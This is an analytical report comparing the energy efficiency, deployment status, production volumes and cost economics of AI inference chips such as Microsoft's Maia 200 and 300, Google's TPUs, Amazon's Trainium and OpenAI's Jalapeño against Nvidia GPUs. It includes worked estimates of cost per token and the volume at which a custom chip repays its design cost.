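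Maia 300 has 1.2 to 1.5 times as much memory bandwidth per kilowatt as Rubin, but Rubin has 1.4 to 1.7 times as much arithmetic throughput per kilowatt. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so a 40% lead over Rubin is plausible for a service that writes long answers from long contexts. Rubin should be better at prefill, so a service that reads large documents and writes short summaries could easily be more efficient on Rubin.

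Jalapeño looks better than Maia 300 in both columns, by about a fifth in bandwidth and a third in arithmetic. These are peak figures, and neither chip was in production in October 2026, but by these figures OpenAI's chip is a more serious rival on energy than Microsoft's choice of a GPU baseline suggests.

### Checking Microsoft's claims against one another

Microsoft also says that a full rack of Maia 300 chips delivers over 2.5 times the performance per watt of its predecessor, alongside the sevenfold gain in tokens. The sevenfold gain comes to 3.5 times per chip, as calculated earlier. After accounting for the 2.6-fold rise in bandwidth, a factor of about 1.36 remains unexplained.

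A limit on response time could make up the difference, as in the earlier example with long conversations, and so could better use of the bandwidth. Maia 200 reached at most 56% of its peak bandwidth in Microsoft's matrix tests, and Maia 300 would need to reach about 76% to make up the whole difference. Maia 300's larger fast network and new softmax instructions should also help.

Maia 300's storage formats with fewer than 3 bits per value might also explain the factor of 1.36. Moving from 4 bits to 3 cuts the data for each token by a quarter, which makes reading it 1.33 times as fast, and going below 3 bits could reach the full 1.36. But if Microsoft compared a 4-bit model on the old chip with a model below 3 bits on the new one, part of the gain would come from compressing the model. Microsoft would then also need to show that the two models' answers were equally good.

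The power figures are consistent with the throughput claim. Maia 300's TDP is 1.27 times Maia 200's, and 3.5 ÷ 1.27 is about 2.8, which fits "more than 2.5". If the two rack claims describe the same workload, they imply that a Maia 300 rack draws less than 2.8 times as much power as a Maia 200 rack. The Maia 200 rack would then draw at least 60 kW.

Microsoft's two comparisons with GPUs are harder to reconcile. Chiappetta (2026), in *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*, reports that Maia 200 has 1.7 times the tokens per watt of "leading GPUs" on AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork, three of Microsoft's workplace products. If Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, its lead over the same GPUs on the same work should be

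1.7 × 2.5 = 4.25 times

Microsoft claims only 1.4 times, so either the GPU systems in the newer comparison are about three times as efficient as those in the older one, or the workloads differ, or both.

A change of GPU generation could explain most of the gap. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin had up to 3.7 times the throughput of GB300 in September 2026, which is roughly 2.3 to 2.8 times the throughput per watt after adjusting for the higher rack power. If the first comparison used GB300 and the second used Rubin, the two claims are nearly consistent.

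Better GPU software could have a similar effect. According to Nvidia, GB300 racks produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on DeepSeek R1 in April 2026 as in their first published results six months earlier, with the same power footprint. Nebius, a cloud company, achieved this gain through software. So Microsoft may have compared both Maia chips with the same GPU, which ran much better software the second time.

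Rubin seems the more likely baseline for Maia 300. Maia 300's bandwidth per kilowatt is 1.2 to 1.5 times Rubin's, which is consistent with a 40% lead. It is about 2.5 times GB300's, so a lead of only 40% over GB300 would be disappointing for a chip that Microsoft designed around memory. This is a guess, because Microsoft may have chosen a cautious number or a workload with more prefill.

Multiplying headline claims can also produce nonsense. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin has up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt in agent sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and larger model. If Maia 200's 1.7 times was a comparison with GB300, Maia 300 would be 4.25 times as efficient as GB300, and Rubin would be seven times as efficient as Maia 300. With Rubin's smaller gain from the MLPerf results, Maia 300 would be 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient as Rubin. Each "up to" figure applies only to the workload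 and speed at which one system did best, so it can't be carried over to a comparison made under other conditions.

Estimates for the same pair of systems can differ by a factor of nearly two. Vera Rubin has 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, on DeepSeek R1, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, puts the gain at up to 10 times at a similar speed per user. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with GB200 running its current software, and they note that the gap is wider against GB200's early results from 2025.

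### What Google, Amazon and OpenAI claim

The other three companies also advertise efficiency, but each chose a different baseline.

| Chip | Claimed gain | Compared with | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | 1.7 times the tokens per watt | "Leading GPUs" | Features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork |
| Maia 300 | 1.4 times the tokens per megawatt | "Leading GPU-based systems" | None |
| Maia 300 | More than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 | Full racks |
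| TPU 8i | Up to 2 times the performance per watt | Google's Ironwood | None |
| Trainium3 | More than 5 times the output tokens per megawatt | Amazon's Trainium2 | Similar speed per user |
| Jalapeño | 1.5 to 1.9 times the tokens per kilowatt | Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 | Three named models, prompt and answer lengths, rated chip power |

Google's claim covers both of its new TPUs, one for training and one for inference. Vahdat doesn't name a workload or a number format. TPU 8i's peak is 10.1 petaFLOPS in FP4, while Ironwood's is about 4.6 in FP8, judging by Microsoft's January comparison. A doubling of performance per watt could therefore come largely from using half as many bits. Vahdat also writes that Google's data centres deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago. That figure includes improvements to chips, software and buildings, so it isn't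 comparable with a claim about one chip.

When Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025, it claimed a fivefold gain over Trainium2 in output tokens per megawatt, at roughly the same speed per user. Those two conditions, counting only output tokens and holding speed roughly constant, make the measure more useful than Google's. It is nearly the same as Microsoft's. But Trainium2 is an older Amazon chip, so the claim doesn't show how Trainium3 compares with a GPU, a TPU or Maia.

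OpenAI gives the most detail. In June 2026, OpenAI promised performance per watt "substantially better" than the state of the art, without numbers. The August results had them:

| Model | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia system, tokens per second per kW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85,448 | 44,960 (GB200) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19,641 | 11,781 (GB300) | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18,195 | 11,862 (GB300) | 1.5 |

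OpenAI divided each chip's output by its rated power, which is 700 W for Jalapeño, 1,200 W for GB200 and 1,400 W for GB300. Jalapeño actually drew 550 W or less during sustained work, so dividing by its rating understates its efficiency. The GPUs may also have drawn less than their ratings, and without their measured power we can't tell which side this method favours.

Multiplying each chip's per-megawatt result by its rated power gives its output. A GB300 produced about 20% more than a Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and about 30% more on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20 to 25%. The Jalapeño still produces more per watt because it uses half the power.

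Jalapeño's lead is smaller when the whole rack's power is counted, because a Jalapeño's share of rack power is 1.8 times its chip rating, while a GB300's is only 1.4 times. The lead would shrink from 1.7 to about 1.3 times on DeepSeek R1 and from 1.5 to about 1.2 times on Kimi K2.5. These are estimates from maximum rack power, but they suggest that roughly half of OpenAI's advantage comes from counting only the accelerators' power. Shan and colleagues also compared the systems using all the power a site draws, and Jalapeño still came first.

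They call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair", because Jalapeño uses the same newer generation of memory as Rubin and will compete with it. Jalapeño also produced more output tokens per megawatt than in the results Nvidia and CoreWeave published for Vera Rubin in July. Those results used speculative decoding, in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, while OpenAI hadn't used it yet. The B0 version of Jalapeño should also add about 25% to performance per watt. Rubin's software was still at an early stage, however, and Nvidia's record with GB300 suggests that it will improve a great deal.

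A test in which every request is the same length may overstate the efficiency of a system that runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, as Microsoft plans to do with Maia 300. The operator can find the ideal split for that test and keep it. Real traffic changes during the day, and chips in the group with less work sit idle while still drawing power. OpenAI runs both phases on the same chips for this reason. Microsoft can move Maia 300 chips between the groups because they are identical, but the tokens per megawatt it gets in practice will depend on how well it predicts the traffic.

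### Results in public benchmarks

MLPerf is the best-known public benchmark for AI hardware. Companies run agreed models under common rules and submit their results to MLCommons, an industry consortium. The accelerators in the April 2026 inference round (version 6.0) came from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Tae Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. The round had no results for Maia, Trainium or any TPU. Google had last entered a TPU in April 2025, with Trillium, which is two generations older than TPU 8i.

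Google appeared in the April round as one of 14 Nvidia partners that submitted results, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. The next round, version 6.1 in September, included the first Vera Rubin results. Nvidia's account of that round covers only its own systems.

An MLPerf entry wouldn't guarantee a clear comparison. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that companies choose which tests to enter. Nvidia showed its records mainly on DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, sometimes with 288 GPUs, while AMD entered systems with eight GPUs and skipped DeepSeek R1. Converting the throughput figures that companies quote from MLPerf into tokens per megawatt also requires a separate power figure.

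InferenceX, the test OpenAI used, reports efficiency directly. SemiAnalysis launched it in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, with tokens per provisioned megawatt among its measures (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025, *InferenceMAX*). It shows results over a range of response speeds, so a company can't hide a slow service behind a high total output.

Jalapeño is the only one of the four companies' newest inference chips with detailed public results of this kind. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and SemiAnalysis watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño beat every Google chip they had been able to test. SemiAnalysis has therefore run at least some TPUs, though probably not TPU 8i, which wasn't yet generally available.

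The main weakness of the Jalapeño results is that the workload, a single prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, is fairly easy to tune for. SemiAnalysis prefers its newer AgentX test, which has long contexts and many turns. Such sessions repeatedly reuse and move the KV cache, so they test the memory and network as well as the chip's arithmetic. OpenAI had no AgentX results in August. Nvidia used AgentX for its claim of 30 times GB300's efficiency, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia published it.

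AgentX would also suit Maia 300, which Microsoft designed for agents and long contexts. Maia chips already run open models, so Microsoft could test a Maia 300 rack on the same models as Nvidia and OpenAI once it has working systems. Microsoft doesn't rent out Maia directly, so it has less commercial reason to publish the results than a company that sells chips.

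## Where the chips run, in what numbers and for whom

Companies often announce an AI chip a year or more before anyone uses it, and the press then compares it with chips already in use. This section distinguishes four stages. A chip is announced when its maker publishes a design and a date. It is at the sample stage when engineers are testing a small number of early chips in a laboratory. It is in production use when it processes requests from real users. It is rentable when outside customers can run their own programs on it, usually by paying a cloud provider by the hour.

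A business that calls an OpenAI model through Azure may get its answer from a Maia 200 that Microsoft runs in production. The business isn't renting that chip, because it doesn't choose it and can't load its own code onto it.

| Chip | Stage in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 200 | Production use | GitHub Copilot and Foundry by the end of 2026 |
| Maia 300 | Announced, with a prototype | Production use from 2027 |
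| Ironwood (TPU v7) | Rentable | – |
| TPU 8i | Announced; still in preparation in August | General availability |
| Trainium3 | Rentable | Sale to other companies' data centres in late 2027 |
| Trainium3SR | Limited preview | More capacity over the next few months |
| Trainium4 | Announced | Production in the second half of 2027 |
| Jalapeño | Samples | First deployment by the end of 2026 |

Selected customers can already use Trainium3SR in preview, but it isn't generally available to rent. Trainium4 may already exist as samples. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that Trainium4's chip-level performance is higher than Amazon projected a year earlier. That assessment could be based on early silicon or on detailed simulations.

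Garman also announced that AWS was renting out servers with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs starting that day, 1 December. Customers can therefore use Rubin, which Maia 300 will compete with, before Maia 300 enters production.

### Where Maia 200 runs

Microsoft first installed Maia 200 in January 2026 in US Central, one of its cloud regions, and planned to add US West 3 near Phoenix, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator*. By October the chip was also running in Europe and Australia, The Straits Times reports. It mostly serves people using Microsoft's own products, and it runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's MAI models and leading open models.

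Distance from the user has little effect on a chat. Phoenix is about 12,500 kilometres from Sydney, and light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip takes at least an eighth of a second. The user waits for that only once, before the answer starts, because the tokens then arrive in a steady stream. An agent running in Sydney that calls the model 100 times in succession would wait at least 12 seconds for round trips. Some customers also require their data to stay in their own region, which is probably a stronger reason to install chips in several parts of the world.

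It isn't clear how much of Microsoft's workload runs on Maia 200. In January, TechRadar wrote that Microsoft was already using the chip in Foundry, but in October, Microsoft's schedule had Foundry moving to Maia 200 by the end of the year. Both can be true if the chip ran only a few of Foundry's models at first.

Microsoft has not ruled out renting Maia to outsiders. TechRadar described wider customer availability as "coming soon" in January, and Microsoft's launch post for Maia 200 invited developers, AI startups and academics to try a preview of its software kit. But outsiders still couldn't rent the chip directly in October.

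### Three hundred thousand chips or a million

In August 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft was in talks with TSMC about capacity to make more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips in 2027. Business Standard ran Bloomberg's summary of the story as *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026). In October, Reuters reported that Microsoft planned to deploy far more in 2027, "potentially more than a million".

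Each Maia 300 accounts for 1.74 kW of its rack's maximum power. The next table converts both figures into gigawatts, then adds the 20% assumed earlier for the building's cooling and power conversion. The last row uses the earlier example of a 100-billion-weight model, where one chip has room for 11 conversations of 131,072 tokens.

| | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks of 96 chips | 3,125 | about 10,400 |
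| Power at the racks | 0.52 GW | 1.74 GW |
| Power including the building | 0.63 GW | 2.09 GW |
| Long conversations held at once | 3.3 million | 11 million |

Microsoft told Reuters that it would roll out "multi-gigawatt deployments" of Maia 300 starting in 2027. If that means at least 2 GW, 300,000 chips would be far too few. A million chips would fall slightly short of 2 GW counting only the racks' power, and would just reach it counting the whole building's. The Straits Times reported "several gigawatts" for the Maia chips. If several means three, Microsoft would need about 1.4 million Maia 300s with the building's power included, or 1.7 million without it.

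However, Microsoft didn't say that it would finish these deployments in 2027. At 300,000 chips a year, it would pass 2 GW after a little over three years if the building's power is included. The early chips should still be running by then, since Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* reports that Wall, who leads the Maia programme, expects Maia 200 to be useful for four or five years. So "multi-gigawatt" fits the August figure if it describes the whole programme. Reuters' figure of a million refers to 2027 alone, so it conflicts with the August figure.

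Microsoft may simply have raised its plans between August and October. The August figure was also a minimum, and it came from negotiations that were still going on. (Another possibility is that somebody counted chiplets. Each Maia 300 has four compute chiplets, so 300,000 chips contain 1.2 million of them. Reuters clearly describes whole chips, though, so this is probably a coincidence.)

The August figure came from people familiar with the talks and concerned manufacturing capacity, which limits how many chips Microsoft can deploy. The October figure came from Microsoft itself, but Microsoft qualified it with "potentially". It seems safest to treat 300,000 as a rough lower estimate for 2027 and a million as what Microsoft hopes for if everything goes well.

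Fitting a million chips into data centres would also be difficult. Microsoft would have to install an average of 29 racks a day throughout 2027, or 57 a day if the first arrived in July. Each rack needs liquid cooling and as much power as a small neighbourhood.

### How many chips Amazon and Google have

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. Microsoft's million Maia 300s, spread evenly over 2027, would come to one every 32 seconds.

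Jassy's figure apparently covers all of Amazon's accelerators, including those it buys from Nvidia. Haranas reports that AWS plans to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, an average of 1 million a year. If the 14-second pace held, that would leave about 1.25 million other accelerators a year, presumably most of them Trainium. The estimate is crude because Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 and may install both kinds faster.

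The financial figures are harder to convert into chip counts. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) puts the annualised revenue of Amazon's chip business above $25 billion, but Amazon also designs Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security. Wallstreetcn reports that customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton rose more than twentyfold in a year. It is hard to estimate from this how many Trainium chips customers will use without the starting figure or the split between the two.

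Usage of Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, is a better sign of demand. Bedrock's token volume grew almost 17-fold in a year, Wallstreetcn reports. Trainium generated most of Bedrock's tokens in 2025. Even if Trainium's share had since fallen from, say, 60% to 30%, it would still be producing more than eight times as many Bedrock tokens as before.

Anthropic uses both Amazon's and Google's chips in large numbers. Business Standard mentions deals for 1 million Trainium chips and TPUs, which could mean a million of each or a million in all. The companies' announcements from October 2025 point to about a million of each. Anthropic said it would use up to a million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Amazon said Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. It had just opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2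 chips for Anthropic that includes a large campus in Indiana.

A contract for "up to" a million chips sets an upper limit, while Amazon's 14-second figure is for chips it is installing. Even so, one outside customer has arranged to use about as many TPUs as the most optimistic 2027 figure for Maia 300. That supports Bloomberg's view in Business Standard that Maia is less mature than its rivals, if maturity means use by other companies, but it doesn't show that the rivals' chips are better.

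Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has installed. Its customers were still renting Ironwood in August 2026, so the earlier comparisons of Maia 300 with TPU 8i are between a chip due in 2027 and one that wasn't yet widely available to rent.

### Chips in other companies' data centres

Until recently, outsiders could use TPUs and Trainium chips only in data centres that Google or Amazon controlled. Both companies have started to change this.

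TPUs seem likely to spread beyond Google's own sites, starting with its largest customers. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Anthropic had ordered about $21 billion worth of racks of Ironwood TPUs directly from Broadcom. The evidence for Meta is weaker. The Information reported in November 2025 that the company was in talks to put TPUs in its own data centres from 2027.

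Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, and Jassy says this is because customers asked for it. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports that he expects a multibillion-dollar business. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links the decision to TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

Trainium3 will be the first chip for sale, according to Xie and colleagues. It will be two years old when it goes on sale, and Trainium4 should be entering production, so outside buyers may get the older chip while AWS installs the newer one. This could suit Amazon, which would have two years of experience with Trainium3's faults and software, and buyers who need capacity, who may care more about price than about having the latest design.

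Amazon prepared for these sales well in advance. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna, its chip design group, into an organisation that reports to Jassy instead of to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account. A group inside AWS would have had a conflict of interest, because selling Trainium chips to another cloud company could take customers away from AWS.

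Amazon is testing Trainium in data centres it doesn't operate. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell an integrated package instead of loose chips. This makes sense because a Trainium3 gets its fast network from the UltraServer around it, and a buyer with only the chip would have to design the switches, cooling and power supply.

### Jalapeño and OpenAI's 10 gigawatts

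OpenAI announced in June that engineering samples of Jalapeño were running AI models, including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, in the laboratory at the clock speed and power it intends for production. By August, when Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the chip again, OpenAI had published efficiency results. Those results also came from runs in OpenAI's laboratory, so they don't show that Jalapeño has moved beyond the sample stage.

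OpenAI plans the first deployment of Jalapeño by the end of 2026, less than four weeks away as of early December. According to Axios, Tan expected Microsoft and other partners to start using Jalapeño commercially before 2027. OpenAI could meet the target with a few racks, so a first deployment in December would be weak evidence of how many chips it will have a year later.

OpenAI's long-term goal is much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they planned to deploy 10 GW of OpenAI-designed accelerators in OpenAI's facilities and its partners' data centres by the end of 2029. They had by then signed a term sheet, which sets out the main terms of a deal and usually comes before a full contract (OpenAI, 2025).

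A Jalapeño's share of rack power is about 1.25 kW. If the whole 10 GW went to racks like today's, OpenAI would need

10,000,000 kW ÷ 1.25 kW = 8 million chips

or about 6.7 million if the 10 GW also had to cover 20% for buildings. Almost all of them would arrive between 2027 and 2029, at an average of 2.2 to 2.7 million a year. The upper figure is higher than the rate at which Amazon was installing accelerators of every kind in autumn 2026. OpenAI plans several generations of chip, though, and later ones may draw more power each, so the real number could be much lower. The gigawatts are a better guide to the scale. An average of 3.3 GW a year is almost twice what a million Maia 300s would need at the racks.

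As OpenAI's partner, Microsoft expects to host Jalapeño in its data centres while it rolls out its own chip for the same models. It also has some rights to OpenAI's hardware work. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Satya Nadella said Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's chip and system designs except those for its consumer devices. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for OpenAI's use, and then extend it.

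If those rights cover Jalapeño, Microsoft could use its ideas in a later Maia or make its own version of the chip. Nadella spoke seven months before OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño and didn't describe the terms in detail. OpenAI may not be able to pass on the technology Broadcom contributed to the chip. Nothing in the October announcement suggests that Maia 300 uses OpenAI's designs.

### What outside customers change

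Outside customers bring in revenue. They also make a chip more widely useful, because they try models and programming methods the owner wouldn't have and find faults the owner would have missed. New models tend to run sooner on chips that many programmers know, such as Nvidia's GPUs.

Selling chips for use in customers' buildings also adds to the seller's obligations. A buyer with 100 of Amazon's larger UltraServers would have 14,400 chips. If each chip fails once in five years on average, as assumed earlier, one would fail about every three hours. Amazon has technicians and spare parts near the chips in its own buildings, and can move work to other machines. For chips in a customer's building, it has to agree in advance who replaces a failed chip, how quickly, and who pays for the lost time. This is another reason to sell complete systems, because a few standard configurations are easier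 for Amazon to support than whatever each buyer might build.

Renting out Maia chips in its own data centres would spare Microsoft travel to customers' sites, but not the software problems. Microsoft can now change Maia's compiler or remove a feature, then fix its own programs the same week. Once thousands of outside programs depended on that feature, Microsoft would have to keep it working or give long notice before removing it.

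Running outsiders' code also requires stricter separation between programs. Maia 200 chips can write directly into one another's memory, which is manageable when Microsoft writes all the programs. If two rival companies rented chips on the same network, Microsoft would have to guarantee that neither could read or overwrite the other's data, and the checks might slow the system somewhat.

A single very large customer is easier to serve than thousands of small ones, because smaller customers expect their existing programs to run with few changes, and that takes much more general software. Anthropic has engineers who write their own kernels for Trainium, so Amazon could win a great deal of business before its software worked well for everyone. Microsoft has had a similar advantage with OpenAI.

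Renting also has risks for the customer. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* warns that a company that tunes its programs to Maia's SRAM layout or communication methods may have to re-engineer them substantially to run them on other chips. Ordinary PyTorch code should be fairly easy to move, while code written in NPL, Microsoft's low-level language for Maia, would probably need a complete rewrite. If Wall is right about Maia 200's useful life, a customer who started in early 2027 and spent a year on tuning would have two or three years left to benefit from it.

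Microsoft has little reason to accept these duties for now. GitHub Copilot and Foundry were still due to move to Maia 200 when it made the October announcement, so its own products could use more chips. Renting out chips would become more attractive if the number of Maia 300 chips were closer to a million than to 300,000.

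## The cost case for owning the chip

As long as Microsoft doesn't rent out Maia, the chip has to pay for itself by making Microsoft's own tokens cheaper. OpenAI is in the same position with Jalapeño, and so are Google and Amazon for the large part of their inference that they run themselves. The argument for owning the chip has five premises:

1. Inference is a large cost, and it grows with use.
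2. The price of a bought GPU includes a high margin for the seller.
3. At sufficient volume, the saving per chip repays the cost of designing it.
4. Power is scarce, so extra output per megawatt is worth paying for.
5. The custom chip stays busy and doesn't fall far behind the GPUs it replaces.

### A bill that grows with use

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2025 that inference would make up the overwhelming majority of future AI cost and called chips "the biggest culprit" in the expense, according to CRN Asia's *Andy Jassy*. Fortune (2025) reports that he expected costs at the largest model makers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to shift from a mix of training and inference to mostly inference.

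Jassy sells inference chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but Bedrock's growth supports his claim. Its volume grew almost 17-fold, so even if the cost of each token had fallen by three-quarters, the total bill would have more than quadrupled.

The size of the bill is harder to estimate. Reuters reports that Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $175 billion in 2026, but that also covers training, buildings and ordinary cloud computing. Still, 1% of that is more than $1.75 billion, which could pay for most of a chip programme.

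### What the buyer of a GPU pays for

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products. That cost was about $29 billion, so customers paid roughly four times what the products cost to make. Nvidia spent another $9.2 billion on operating expenses such as research and sales. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue.

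Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia earned its average margin on those sales, these customers paid about $45 billion above production cost in three months. They couldn't save all of that by making their own chips, because they would have to pay for the research. But Xie and colleagues, quoting Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's line "your margin is my opportunity," see a huge opening for Amazon in these markups.

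Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one Blackwell GPU. The last entry in the table is the rest of that cost.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| HBM | $2,900 |
| Joining the chiplets and memory in one package | $1,100 |
| Losses when packaging fails | about $1,000 |
| Processor chiplets | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |
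| Total | about $6,400 |

The Business Engineer gives a selling price of $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a margin of about 82%. That is higher than Nvidia's overall margin, perhaps because Nvidia earns less on the other equipment it sells. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the GPU module, not servers or racks.

The breakdown also limits what a custom chip can save. The processor chiplets, the part a hyperscaler's engineers mostly design, make up only a seventh of the cost. Memory makes up nearly half, and the hyperscaler still has to buy it. At the B200's price of about $15 per gigabyte, Maia 300's 288 GB would cost $4,350, and its newer HBM4 probably costs more. Spending on components for AI chips rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the increase to HBM. Nvidia, with $390 billion in supply commitments, may also get better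 terms from suppliers than Microsoft.

Design partners take a margin too. When Epoch AI estimates what Google pays for a TPU, it adds Broadcom's profit margin to the production cost. Broadcom also contributed connectivity and other expertise to Jalapeño. Wheatley (2026), in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*, reported that the partner's business was doing well out of this trend. The effect on price is

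price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A module that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $25,600 at a 75% margin. If a design partner took a 50% margin instead, which is an assumption, the customer would pay $12,800, or half as much.

### Cost per token

The purchase price is only part of what a token costs:

cost per token = (yearly capital cost + power + operation) ÷ tokens produced in the year

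This example compares an invented custom chip with an invented GPU. The custom chip costs $25,000 installed, including its share of the rack and network. It draws 1.74 kW, like a Maia 300, and produces 4,000 tokens per second at full load. The GPU costs $50,000 installed, draws 3 kW and produces 5,000 tokens per second. Both last five years and are busy 70% of the time. Electricity costs $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, and operating costs cover the building, repairs and staff.

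| Per year | Custom chip | Bought GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Power | $1,200 | $2,100 |
| Operation | $1,800 | $2,900 |
| Total | $8,000 | $15,000 |
| Tokens produced | 88 billion | 110 billion |
| Cost per million tokens | 9.1 cents | 13.6 cents |

In this invented example, the custom chip costs $0.91 per hour and the other chip costs $1.71. The custom chip is slower, but its tokens still cost a third less. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives hourly costs of $1.05 for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300, a somewhat larger gap than in the example.

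Actual costs per token vary widely with the workload. In OpenAI's August test, a GB300 processed about 16,500 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1. At $2.31 an hour, that comes to 3.9 cents per million tokens. But only a ninth of the tokens processed were answer tokens, so a million answer tokens cost about 35 cents.

### How many chips repay the design

The example leaves out the cost of designing the custom chip, which a company pays whether it makes one chip or a million. The number of chips it needs follows from

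break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per equivalent unit of output

A custom chip does less work than a GPU, so replacing one GPU takes 1.25 custom chips. Together they cost $50,000 over five years, compared with $75,000 for the GPU, so the saving is $25,000 for each GPU replaced.

Suppose the design costs $2 billion. That would pay 800 engineers $500,000 a year for four years and leave $400 million for prototypes, design software and the masks that print the circuits. The company then has to replace

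$2 billion ÷ $25,000 = 80,000 GPUs

which takes 100,000 custom chips. Microsoft's lower figure for Maia 300 in 2027, about 300,000 chips, is three times that. On these assumptions it would save $6 billion over five years, or $4 billion after the design cost. A company that needed only 10,000 GPUs would save $250 million and lose $1.75 billion.

A shorter design process should cost less. Shan and colleagues put the time from hiring Jalapeño's first team members to tape-out at about 16 months. That is longer than OpenAI's figure of nine months, which is measured from the initial design, but much shorter than the four years assumed here.

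Some published calculations are more favorable to custom chips. Live in the Future puts Nvidia's gross profit on a B200 at $28,500. If a company saved all of that on every chip, it would break even after 70,000 chips. No company could save that much, because its suppliers and design partner also need to make a profit.

Amazon expects Trainium to save it tens of billions of dollars in capital spending per year once it operates at scale. Its installation rate suggested roughly 1.25 million non-Nvidia accelerators a year. Saving $20 billion on that many would mean $16,000 each, close to the $15,000 of capital per custom chip in the example.

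Amazon also expects an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" (several percentage points). A $20 billion saving spread over five or six years is $3.3 to $4 billion a year, or 2.3 to 2.8% of AWS's $142 billion annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Later years' savings would add to that, so the two forecasts, both Amazon's own, are roughly consistent.

### Idle chips and late chips

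The next table adds the $2 billion design cost to the custom chip's cost per token. In the late cases, the chip arrives a year behind schedule and competes with a newer GPU that produces 40% more tokens for the same total cost.

| Case | Custom chip, per million tokens | Bought GPU, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 chips, on time | 10.6 cents | 13.6 cents |
| 1 million chips, on time | 9.5 cents | 13.6 cents |
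| 300,000 chips, busy only 50% of the time | 14.8 cents | 13.6 cents |
| 300,000 chips, a year late | 10.6 cents | 9.7 cents |
| 1 million chips, a year late | 9.5 cents | 9.7 cents |

Low utilisation is a problem for the custom chip only if the GPU would have been busier. If both were idle equally often, both would become more expensive, but the custom chip would still be cheaper than the GPU. However, an operator can find other work for a GPU more easily than for a custom chip. With 300,000 chips and the GPU busy 70% of the time, the custom chip has to be busy at least 54% of the time to be cheaper.

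Outside customers can take on some of the risk that chips sit idle. In early 2026, Amazon said Trainium2 was largely sold out and Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had also reserved a significant part of Trainium4, about 18 months before broad availability. A customer that commits to paying for capacity bears the cost if it leaves the chips idle. Microsoft has no outside customers renting Maia chips, so it bears that cost itself.

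A year's delay would raise the break-even volume from 100,000 custom chips to 700,000. The newer GPU produces 7,000 tokens per second, so replacing it would take 1.75 custom chips, and the saving per GPU would fall from $25,000 to $5,000. A programme of 300,000 chips would lose $1.1 billion instead of gaining $4 billion. A six-month delay, the minimum reported for Maia 200, would raise the break-even volume to about 187,000 if GPUs improved at the same pace.

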